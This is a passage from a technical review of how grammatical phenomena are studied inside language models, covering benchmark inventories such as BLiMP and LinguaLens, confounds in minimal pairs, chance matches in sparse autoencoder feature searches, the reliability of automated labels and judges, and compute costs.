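Whether a study counts as covering negative polarity items, such as "any" and "ever", depends on how the list of phenomena is drawn up. Linguists call the rule about where these words may occur licensing. It is unclear where Holmes places licensing, because the appendix by Waldis and colleagues lists it under syntax, while Graichen and colleagues report it under semantics. The review puts licensing and negation in one category, so a study of negation that never uses "any" or "ever" counts toward the same category as a study of licensing.

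LinguaLens lists "any" only as an existential quantifier, alongside "some". A search based on this list might find an SAE feature that responds to "any" but would not test whether the model links the word to a preceding "not".

Suppose a study runs BLiMP's seven sets on negative polarity items and nothing else. Its coverage is

- 7 of 67 BLiMP phenomena, or 10%
- 1 of 12 BLiMP categories, or 8%
- 1 of 66 Holmes phenomena, or 1.5%
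- 1 of 11 review categories, or 9%
- none of the 145 LinguaLens entries

A coverage percentage is uninformative unless the researcher names the inventory it is measured against. For example, a study that uses all of BLiMP covers 100% of that benchmark's phenomena but only about a dozen of the 66 in Holmes, or about 18%.

The inventory also affects average scores. BLiMP has eight sets for determiner-noun agreement and four for quantifiers, so the former counts twice as much in the overall average. Nothing about English justifies that ratio. Yet BLiMP has become the default list for this research, used by 29 of the 42 studies in the review that use a benchmark.

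### Edits that change more than the phenomenon

Jing and colleagues ask for a small edit that preserves the meaning, and their guidelines also require the result to be grammatical. For many phenomena, no edited sentence meets all three conditions. For example, removing a plural changes how many things the sentence is about, and changing the past tense to the present changes when the event happens.

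The faulty pair "I like these books" and "I like these book" can also mislead the search. "These" is plural in both sentences, so an SAE feature that registers a plural phrase may be active in both. The search would then discard that feature but keep one that responds only to the noun's ending. "I like the books" and "I like the book" would be a better pair, because the edit is just as small, both sentences are grammatical, and their meanings differ only in number.

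"Her eyes shine like stars" and "Her eyes shine" are both grammatical, but the edit removes the comparison, the word "like", the noun "stars" and some of the sentence's length. Over 50 pairs, the nouns vary and their effects largely cancel out. The rest doesn't cancel, because most of the edits remove it:

average internal difference = effect of the phenomenon + effect of everything else that regularly changes with it

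Two more sentences would help separate these effects. "Her eyes shine brightly" puts an adverb in place of the missing phrase, and "Her eyes look like her sister's" keeps "like" but uses it in a literal comparison. An SAE feature for similes should be inactive in both.

Some of the datasets also mix different kinds of contrast. In the dataset for verb-forming suffixes, one pair changes "stabilize the situation" to the ungrammatical "stable the situation", while another changes "solidify their position" to "make their position … solid", which is grammatical and means the same thing. In the dataset for information that the listener already knows, one pair changes "the blue notebook" to the ungrammatical "blue notebook", while another changes "That customer" to "A customer".

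Suppose half of the edits for a phenomenon introduce an error. An SAE feature that is active in every well-formed sentence and inactive in every faulty one would then have p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0.5. The LinguaLens formulas would give it a sufficiency of 1, a necessity of 0.5 and an FRC of 0.67, although it has nothing to do with the phenomenon. That FRC is within the range of averages that Jing and colleagues report for their levels and languages, 0.64 to 0.86. The score alone would not reveal that the feature is irrelevant, but their check for features that are active almost everywhere might.

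Jing and colleagues did test three SAE features on related phenomena, which is a good way to detect such problems. Their past-tense feature was active in all 80 past-tense examples and in none of the examples with the suffixes "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness". These suffixes are easier cases than the participle in "has walked", which looks exactly like the past tense and has its own entry in the inventory.

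Other entries can't be tested with a pair of sentences in which only one has the phenomenon. LinguaLens lists grammatical person, which distinguishes the speaker, the addressee and others. Every ordinary English sentence has a subject in some person, so an edit can change "I" to "she" but can't remove person. Turn-taking concerns who speaks when, so a pair would have to contrast whole conversations. For such phenomena, researchers have to compare several values of a feature or use longer texts, and the results are hard to compare directly with those from minimal pairs.

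### Four sources of sentences

| Source | Cost | Naturalness | Main confound | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Expert time for each template, then almost nothing | Low | Repeated sentence structures | People judge a sample |
| Textbooks and papers | Expert time for each example | Varied, but invented to make a point | Individual words in small sets | The linguist's own judgement |
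| Annotated treebanks | Low once the annotation exists | High before the edit | Differences in word frequency | Depends on correct annotation |
| Language models | Low | Fluent, but often stereotyped | Recurring cue words | People review the output |

Templates produce the most pairs per dollar. The human check of BLiMP covered five pairs for each phenomenon, or 335 of 67,000. Such a small sample can expose a faulty template, because all pairs from that template share the fault, but it will miss most of the individual pairs in which the words don't fit together. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark that also compares how other benchmarks get their sentences, describes a cheaper variant, used for CLiMP (Chinese) and CLAMS (five languages), of translating an English vocabulary and adapting the English templates. This saves expert time, but the list of phenomena starts from English.

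Examples from linguistics papers, which the Japanese benchmark JBLiMP uses, are more varied, and an expert has already judged them. But they are few, and models may have read the papers. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn to translate during training, leaves out the JBLiMP phenomena that involve long-range dependencies. Models had scored as low as 17% on these, far below chance, which means they usually preferred the sentences that linguists reject. They may have followed word frequency or some other cue, in which case a difference in how the models represent the two sentences would reflect that cue. Leaving these phenomena out makes sense when checking basic ability, but in a study of coverage it would remove the cases that models get wrong.

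A treebank is a collection of real sentences with their grammatical structure marked, so a program can find a subject and its verb and change one of them. This works only for phenomena that the annotation marks, and treebanks label subjects, for example, but not polite requests. RuBLiMP instead takes sentences from open text collections, alters them by rule and filters out material that models could have seen in training.

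Altering a real sentence doesn't remove every confound. Li and Kim list word frequency, length, plausibility and world knowledge among the things that influence a sentence's probability. Replacing "bark" with "barks" doesn't change most of these, but one form may be much more common than the other. Testing the swap in both directions helps, because the more common form is then correct in only half of the pairs.

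Language models can supply sentences for phenomena that no treebank marks. For each LinguaLens entry, people wrote five pairs and a language model expanded them to 50, so about 6,500 of the 7,250 pairs began as model output. Volunteers edited the pairs, and those who built the Chinese set reviewed the English one and vice versa. Jing and colleagues do not report how many pairs the reviewers rejected or how often reviewers agreed with each other. They did compare GPT-4o's labels for SAE features with the judgments of three linguists, who agreed with it on 279 of 290. The sentences needed a similar check, since even some of the examples printed in the paper break the rules.

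A set of pairs that works for one method may also be unsuitable for another. LINDSEA has minimal pairs for Indonesian, but some of them depend on which sentence is more plausible, and its creators tested models by prompting them. *Copy First, Translate Later* considers LINDSEA unsuitable for scoring by probability and finds no replacement. It instead measures how well the model predicts unseen Indonesian text, which doesn't test any particular phenomenon.

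Graichen and colleagues found that probing studies more often use natural text, while behavioural studies mostly use controlled sentences. When the two kinds of study disagree about a phenomenon, the different sentences may be the cause, rather than the different methods.

### A hundred languages, one kind of rule

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), by Jaap Jumelet and others, has by far the widest range of languages. Its test pairs were generated automatically from Universal Dependencies, the multilingual treebank collection. They cover subject-verb and subject-participle agreement, each for number, person and gender. Each pair contrasts a correct form with one that has the wrong value, such as a plural verb for a singular subject or a third-person verb for a second-person one. The team also separated sentences in which the subject comes first from those in which the verb does.

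The procedure produced 1.4 million pairs. Balancing reduced these to 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, an average of about 1,270 per language. The pairs cover subject-verb agreement in number for 90 languages, but participle agreement in person for only three. Even within agreement, most combinations of language and condition have no pairs.

The procedure doesn't work for languages whose verbs don't agree with their subjects, such as Mandarin, because there is no agreement to change. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* acknowledges a strong bias towards Indo-European languages, partly because they dominate the treebanks and partly because these kinds of agreement are more common in Indo-European languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* uses the benchmark for English and five other European languages but has to use other material for Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian.

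The test is also easy. *Copy First, Translate Later* cites an average of 95.8% on European languages for Goldfish models, which have 125 million parameters. When small models score this high, the benchmark can hardly rank larger ones. Easy items are less of a drawback for studies of internals, because a model has to handle a phenomenon before researchers can look for the mechanism behind its success.

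MultiBLiMP is so large that it supplied 77% of the agreement scores when Graichen and colleagues combined accuracy scores for 113 languages from 76 studies. Their finding that models do well on agreement across languages therefore rests largely on one procedure and its fairly simple sentences.

### Benchmarks for a single language

Benchmarks designed for one language can include phenomena that a procedure shared across languages leaves out. RuBLiMP has 45 sets of Russian pairs. Russian marks gender in the past tense and has a rich case system, which allows contrasts that English doesn't. ZhoBLiMP has 118 sets for Mandarin, almost twice as many as BLiMP has for English. *Copy First, Translate Later* retains Chinese phenomena such as the *ba* construction, which puts the object before the verb. CLiMP tests whether models prefer a classifier that suits its noun, and SLING, another Chinese benchmark,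 adds aspect, which marks whether an event is complete or ongoing.

Such benchmarks are hard to compare. If a model scores 90% on RuBLiMP and 80% on ZhoBLiMP, it may handle Russian better, or the Mandarin sets may be harder. Graichen and colleagues recommend a compromise and give as an example the Spanish version of SyntaxGym, which keeps phenomena that Spanish shares with English and adds the subjunctive and flexible word order. "Quiero que vengas" ("I want you to come") requires the subjunctive "vengas", and the ordinary present "vienes" would be wrong. The shared phenomena allow comparisons between languages, and the added ones test what is particular to Spanish.

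Few researchers have used these resources so far. Graichen and colleagues found too little work with CLiMP, SLING and RuBLiMP to analyse it separately. They also estimate that accuracy rises by about seven points with each step up a scale of how much digital material a language has, although differences in test material may explain part of the increase.

### A coverage table for a small study

Suppose a team studies eight phenomena in English, Russian and Mandarin with two models, A and B. The team has minimal pairs for some of the phenomena and writes its own English sentences for passives, similes and politeness. It probes model A in all three languages but model B only in English, and it has time for four interventions. In the table, "both" means a probe and an intervention, and "n/a" means the language lacks the phenomenon.

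| Phenomenon | English, A | English, B | Russian, A | Russian, B | Mandarin, A | Mandarin, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb number agreement | both | probe | both | empty | n/a | n/a |
| Past-tense gender agreement | n/a | n/a | probe | empty | n/a | n/a |
| Classifiers | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | probe | empty |
| Negative polarity items | both | probe | empty | empty | probe | empty |
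| Reflexives | both | probe | empty | empty | probe | empty |
| Passive | probe | probe | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Simile | probe | probe | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Politeness | probe | probe | empty | empty | empty | empty |

The team could truthfully announce a study of eight phenomena, three languages and two models with causal evidence, even though the study fills 17 of the 38 applicable cells (45%) and has interventions in only four of the 38 (11%). No phenomenon has results in all three languages. The study covers four of the systematic review's 11 categories. Similes and politeness don't count towards these because the review is about syntax.

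Real research has the same pattern on a larger scale. Waldis and colleagues reviewed 274 probing studies, which covered 289 tasks and 161 models, or 46,529 possible pairs of task and model. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks and RoBERTa on 42%. Part-of-speech tagging was the most popular task, but only 23% of the models had been tested on it.

A table like this also shows how much work the next step would take. In the hypothetical study, five of the 21 empty cells need only computing time, because the team has the sentences but hasn't run them through model B. Filling the other 16 would require eight new sets of sentences, five in Russian and three in Mandarin.

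## Chance findings, missing features and computing cost

Even with good test sentences, a broad search produces more false matches by chance than a narrow one because it makes many more comparisons, and researchers have less time to check each match. The risk is greatest with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because their dictionaries contain so many candidate features.

### How many matches chance produces

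Suppose a researcher has 50 sentence pairs for a phenomenon and looks at an SAE feature that has nothing to do with it. In each pair, the feature is equally likely to be more active in either sentence, like a coin toss. The probability that the sentence with the phenomenon wins at least 40 times is

P(40 or more of 50) = [C(50,40) + C(50,41) + … + C(50,50)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000012

where C(50,40) is the number of ways to choose 40 pairs out of 50. That is only 1.2 in 100,000. With 100,000 candidates, though, the researcher should expect about one false match for each phenomenon in each layer. LinguaLens has 145 phenomena and 32 layers, or 4,640 combinations, which gives about 5,500 false matches.

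The real dictionaries are larger. THU-KEG's *OpenSAE-LLaMA-3.1-Layer_13*, one of the SAEs used in LinguaLens, is 8.59 gigabytes, which corresponds to 262,144 SAE features at 32 bits per number, or twice as many at 16 bits. With 262,144 features, the same calculation gives about 14,500 false matches.

These totals illustrate the problem but aren't estimates of how many LinguaLens matches are false. Most SAE features are inactive in most sentences, so they can't match anything. At most 128 are active for any token, so a pair of 15-token sentences activates at most 30 × 128 = 3,840. Over 50 pairs, there are at most 192,000 activations, so no more than 192,000 / 40 = 4,800 SAE features can be active in 40 or more pairs. With 4,800 candidates, chance would produce about 270 false matches across the whole inventory.

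Treating the LinguaLens pairs as independent coin tosses also underestimates the number of false matches. The pairs aren't independent, because a language model expanded five examples into 50. If the 50 pairs carried only as much information as ten independent ones, an irrelevant SAE feature would have a 5.5% chance of matching at least 80% of them.

### Held-out pairs, shuffled labels and corrections

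The simplest remedy is to select SAE features on some pairs and score them on others. For example, a researcher could pick the ten best features on 25 pairs and test only those on the other 25. An irrelevant feature has a 0.2% chance of matching at least 20 of the 25 new pairs. If every selected feature were irrelevant, about 95 features would still pass by chance across all 4,640 searches. Pairs that derive from the same example have to stay in the same half, or the test pairs aren't new.

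Jing and colleagues don't describe held-out pairs or a correction for multiple tests in the body of their paper. They do discard SAE features with a small average effect before ranking the rest. This saves work but doesn't remove chance matches, because a feature that matches 40 of 50 pairs by luck may also have a large average effect.

Shuffling the labels shows how good a match chance can produce in a particular dataset. The researcher swaps the two labels in randomly chosen pairs, repeats the whole search and records the best score. After 1,000 shuffles, a genuine match should beat the best score from at least 950 of them. The test automatically accounts for SAE features that are inactive or duplicate each other, and it needs only stored activations.

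A Bonferroni correction instead divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For one phenomenon in one layer, with 262,144 candidates, an SAE feature would have to match 43 of 50 pairs. For the entire inventory, with 1.2 billion tests, it would have to match 47. Such a strict threshold also rejects an SAE feature that really responds to metaphor but misses a fifth of the examples. Using more pairs lowers the required share of matches. With 200 pairs, 146 matches (73%) would meet the threshold for the entire inventory.

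The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and probably suits an inventory better. It limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. At a 5% limit, a list of 1,000 accepted matches should contain at most about 50 false ones.

None of these methods detects a confound that affects every pair. If all the similes contain "like", the held-out similes contain it too.

### Features that respond to cue words

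In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested directly for such confounds. They studied reasoning rather than grammar, but like LinguaLens, they looked for SAE features that separate two kinds of text. They selected 100 features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

They then took the words that activated each SAE feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into text without any reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. For the remaining features, a language model wrote text that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. No SAE feature met all of their criteria for representing reasoning.

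Their explanation is that sparsity favours fixed cues. Suppose a hidden state contains a cue with a strength of 1, such as the word "wait". The rest of the reasoning varies between texts and spreads over 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. A common sparsity penalty shrinks every activation by a fixed amount, say 0.25, and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps 0.75 of its strength. For the rest, measured in squared length,

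share kept ≤ √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u

where u is the cutoff divided by the typical strength, here 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5. The result is 1.4%, so the SAE loses nearly all of the variable part.

Ma and colleagues present this as a simplified model, but it would explain why metaphor, which has no fixed cue, had the lowest score in the earlier version of LinguaLens. A researcher could easily run the injection test on politeness by adding "please" to a rude sentence ("Please get lost") and leaving it out of a polite one ("I'd be grateful if you sat down").

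### Rare, split and absorbed features

A search can also fail because the SAE has no suitable feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) described a complete list of a model's features as an ambitious dream of the field. Rare phenomena are one obstacle to such a list. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled which properties of a hidden state an SAE learns. In the simplest case, an SAE with N entries learns the N most frequent properties, because these reduce its total error the most. An SAE could therefore easily lack a feature for a construction as rare as the pseudo-cleft.

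A larger dictionary should help, but possibly less than its size suggests. Some properties vary along several dimensions, like the points on a circle, and an SAE can keep reducing its error by covering the same circle with more and more entries. In the model, the frequency of the i-th most common property falls as i^−(1+α), and the error on a property falls as n^−β when it has n entries. If β is smaller than α,

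number of properties found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many properties. In a simulation with just one property of this kind, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million properties.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, and their own experiments cast doubt on it. When they also varied how strongly a property was present, which they consider more realistic, adding entries beyond about two per dimension no longer improved their SAEs. SAEs for Gemma-2-2b also had few entries with nearly identical directions.

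Even a common phenomenon may lack an SAE feature of its own. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes two ways this happens. In splitting, several narrow features each represent part of a concept. In absorption, a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

Both can lower a LinguaLens score even if the model represents the phenomenon well. If five SAE features each respond to a fifth of all plural nouns and never to singular ones, each has a sufficiency of 0.2 and a necessity of 1, so its feature representation confidence (FRC) is 0.33. The plural feature in Pythia-70m that responds mainly to nouns for people may be a case of splitting.

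Suppose a general plural feature is inactive for "dogs" because a "dogs" feature already carries the plural. If this happens in 30% of the sentences, the general feature's FRC is 0.82. The feature looks like a good match, but ablating it leaves the plural intact in those sentences. This kind of absorption could contribute to the weak ablation results in LinguaLens, although Jing and colleagues didn't test for it.

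A search over groups of SAE features could find a phenomenon that is split across several features. But 262,144 features form about 34 billion pairs, so chance matches would be a far greater problem than in a search over single features.

It is hard to measure how much an SAE misses, because nobody has a list of everything a real model represents. Such a list does exist for artificial data, and Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 known directions in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active entries per input and 23.4% with 50. These rates don't measure recovery in Llama, but they show how sensitive recovery can be to one setting.

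### Structure that no single direction captures

Grammar often depends on which word fills which position. "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so a list of words can't distinguish them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* measured how well SAE features match combinations such as "actor" as a subject. The quality score is the probability that the best SAE feature is more active when the combination is present than when it is absent, so guessing would score 50%. The supervised SAEs were given the correct combinations during training. R² measures how well each SAE reconstructs the hidden states.

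| Model | R², ordinary / supervised | Quality, ordinary / supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 / 0.968 | 72.5% / 99.99% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 / 0.965 | 80.8% / 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 / 0.998 | 94.1% / 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 / 0.991 | 97.9% / 99.5% |

For ModernBERT, the ordinary SAE reconstructs the hidden states slightly better than the supervised one but matches the combinations much worse. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right categories.

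The ordinary SAEs do well on the two language models, but the test is easy. Every sentence has the same structure, with 77 occupations and five verbs, so there are only 159 combinations of word and position. Ordinary text has far more, and 10,000 nouns in ten positions, for example, would need 100,000 SAE features. The paper proposes that models instead store words and positions as separate vectors and multiply them. "Subject" would then correspond to a set of directions, one for each word that can fill the position. This might explain why Solinsky and Pakhomov found no SAE feature for subjects in Pythia-70m, though the paper doesn't cover that model.

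A property can also be represented linearly but be too widely spread for any one SAE feature to capture. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), single SAE features in GPT-2 small explained less than 6% of the variance in whether an answer was correct, while linear probes explained more than 35%.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The test includes hard cases, such as a related word in a different sense. Methods such as difference-in-means were best at detection, and prompting was best at steering. Wu and colleagues conclude that SAEs "are not competitive" on either task.

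The comparison puts SAEs at some disadvantage. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the SAE features, so a wrong description counts against the SAE. The competing methods learned each concept from up to 144 examples, whereas the SAEs learned their features without labels. Choosing the SAE features with labelled data, as in *Steering LLMs?*, narrows the gap between SAEs and the competing methods in steering.

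Labels don't close the gap in every case, though. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen language, in which difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied to hidden states and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole difference. They also cite classification studies in which stronger conventional baselines reduced the apparent advantage of SAEs.

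Defenders of SAEs can reply that these benchmarks test known targets, while SAEs are meant for discovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues partly agree. They recommend an ordinary probe for a known target, and see more value in an SAE when researchers can reuse its features for many questions or find something they weren't looking for. The LinguaLens inventory consists of known targets, so by this standard a probe is the natural first choice for each. The case for an SAE is stronger when a researcher wants to compare all 145 phenomena using one set of features.

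### Reliability of automated labels

Nobody can read the examples for hundreds of thousands of SAE features, so language models do most of the labelling. In LinguaLens, the linguists disagreed with only 3.8% of GPT-4o's labels. But at that rate, if GPT-4o judged the ten best SAE features for each phenomenon in each layer, about 1,760 of its 46,400 judgments would be wrong.

Agreement on a label also doesn't show that the label predicts when an SAE feature is active. The descriptions in the study by Andrylie and colleagues predicted this only moderately well. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it rests on selected activating examples, moderately supported if it predicts activity in new examples, and more strongly supported if it also holds up against counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. They also cite tests in which SAEs for models with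 random weights received interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A high average score may therefore be poor evidence of what a model has learned.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead use the weights alone to calculate which words an SAE feature recognises or promotes. They call a feature semantic if its top words are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect concentrates on a few words. Llama-3-70B-Instruct also classified 1,000 semantic and 1,000 non-semantic features per layer, and its labels matched theirs with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Because the two groups were the same size, this corresponds to 91.5% agreement. Both methods are automatic, so the figure does not measure error against human judgment.

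Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the SAE features in the two Gemma-2 models count as semantic, though the exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the SAE features promote a cluster of related words. The representative politeness feature in LinguaLens is in that layer, so it may mainly promote words such as "please". Comparing the feature's direction with the model's vocabulary could check this in seconds.

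### Reliability of language-model judges

When a language model judges an intervention, the quality of the text may affect its judgment. Jing and colleagues suspect this is why the success rates for random SAE features in LinguaLens weren't close to 50%. They add that the control rates for ablation typically exceed 50%, but their table shows this for only one phenomenon in five.

Another weakness of the ablation control is that most of the random SAE features may have been inactive. If the researchers drew them from the whole dictionary, setting most of them to zero would have changed nothing, because at most 12,800 of the 262,144 features, or 5%, are active anywhere in a 100-token text. Yet GPT-4o judged the phenomenon less prominent in 20% to 52% of the control trials. Most of those verdicts would then reflect random variation in the generated text or errors by the judge. However, in the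 trials with several SAE features, ablating more random ones did change the verdicts, which complicates this explanation.

Liu and Deng used a better control, comparing each semantic feature with a non-semantic one that was active on the same word and had a direction of similar length. In 88% to 100% of the comparisons, removing the semantic feature had a larger effect on the word it was supposed to promote. They measured the change in the word's score directly, so they needed no judge.

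Random errors by a judge make real effects look smaller:

observed difference = (2 × accuracy − 1) × true difference

If an intervention truly succeeds in 80% of trials and the control in 40%, a judge with 75% accuracy would report 65% and 45%, shrinking the difference from 40 points to 20. Systematic errors are worse because they can create an effect where none exists, for instance if the judge rates clumsy text as less polite.

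### Counting the experiments

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of phenomena. The 67 phenomena in BLiMP form 67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 pairs, and the 145 in LinguaLens form 10,440. Comparing every LinguaLens pair in each of 32 layers takes 334,080 comparisons, and doing so for five models in three languages each takes about 5 million.

A computer can compare stored lists of units or SAE features quickly, so the main difficulty is again statistical. If all 145 phenomena were unrelated, a 5% threshold would still produce about 520 apparent relationships among the 10,440 pairs. Experiments on the model itself require far more computation. The rough estimates here assume one 32-layer model with eight billion parameters and 50 sentence pairs for each of the 145 phenomena. Processing one sentence counts as one run, and a backward pass counts as two.

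| Method | Runs | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 14,500 | Training the probes |
| SAE search | Equivalent to 77,000 | Training the SAEs |
| Ablation, tested on the same phenomenon | 14,500 | As many runs again for each random control |
| Ablation, tested on all phenomena | 2.1 million | As many runs again for each random control |
| Circuits by EAP-IG with five steps | 123,000 | Testing each circuit at several sizes |
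| Circuits by patching every edge | 236 million | None, but this assumes GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges |

Probes take little compute because one run provides the hidden states for all layers. They usually need more than 50 pairs, but using ten times as many would still take less compute than testing every ablation on every phenomenon. That test is among the most compute-intensive comparisons, but it is also the most informative because it is the one that can show whether two phenomena depend on the same units.

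*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that an SAE takes orders of magnitude less compute than training the model. For a team that uses an existing model, however, the relevant comparison is with probes. If each layer has 262,144 SAE features, the 32 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B have about 69 billion parameters in total, more than eight times as many as the model. If each SAE is as large as the one for layer 13, together they take up about 275 gigabytes. Teams that use published SAEs don't have to train them, but they still have to store them and do the encoding.

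Labelling features adds to the cost. Andrylie and colleagues paid about $50 to label 540 SAE features, including $45 to check the descriptions. At that price, labelling all 8.4 million SAE features in the 32 layers would cost about $780,000. Labelling only the ten best features for each phenomenon in each layer would cost about $4,300.

Producing more test sentences is cheap by comparison. Wu and colleagues generated examples for less than $0.00006 each, so 200 pairs for every LinguaLens phenomenon would cost less than $4. Checking all 29,000 pairs by hand would take about 240 hours at 30 seconds each.

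### The gap in model size

Broad studies of grammar inside language models have applied probes to models with up to 70 billion parameters, but other methods only to much smaller ones. The table lists what appear to be the largest examples.

| Evidence | Largest model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A separate probe for each dataset | Llama-2, 70 billion | 66 phenomena in Holmes |
| Probes tested across phenomena | Qwen3, 14 billion | 67 phenomena in BLiMP |
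| SAE search | At most 9 billion | 67 phenomena in BLiMP |
| Ablation of units | 7.2 billion | 67 phenomena in BLiMP |
| Circuits | 8 billion | 10 tasks, five of them on linguistic form |

The result for Llama-2 is also the least informative, because Holmes uses only the last layer and doesn't check large models for memorisation. Studies of larger models have been less broad. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* includes a 20-billion-parameter model but uses only one sentence structure. Acevedo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but didn't distinguish individual phenomena.

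Findings from small models may not hold for larger ones. Li and Kim's probes, for example, succeeded on far more BLiMP sets in the largest model than in the smallest. No study has made a comparable comparison across model sizes using ablation or circuit analysis, so it is unclear whether phenomena share more or fewer units in larger models.

Jing and colleagues name computing limits as the reason they studied only Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE's cost grows faster than the width of the hidden state. If the dictionary has r entries for every unit and the hidden state has d units, then

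SAE parameters ≈ 2 × r × d²

For Llama-3.1-8B, with d = 4,096 and r = 64, this gives 2.1 billion per layer. A model with a hidden state four times as wide would need 34 billion per layer. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property needs only one weight per unit, or 16,384 for the wider model.
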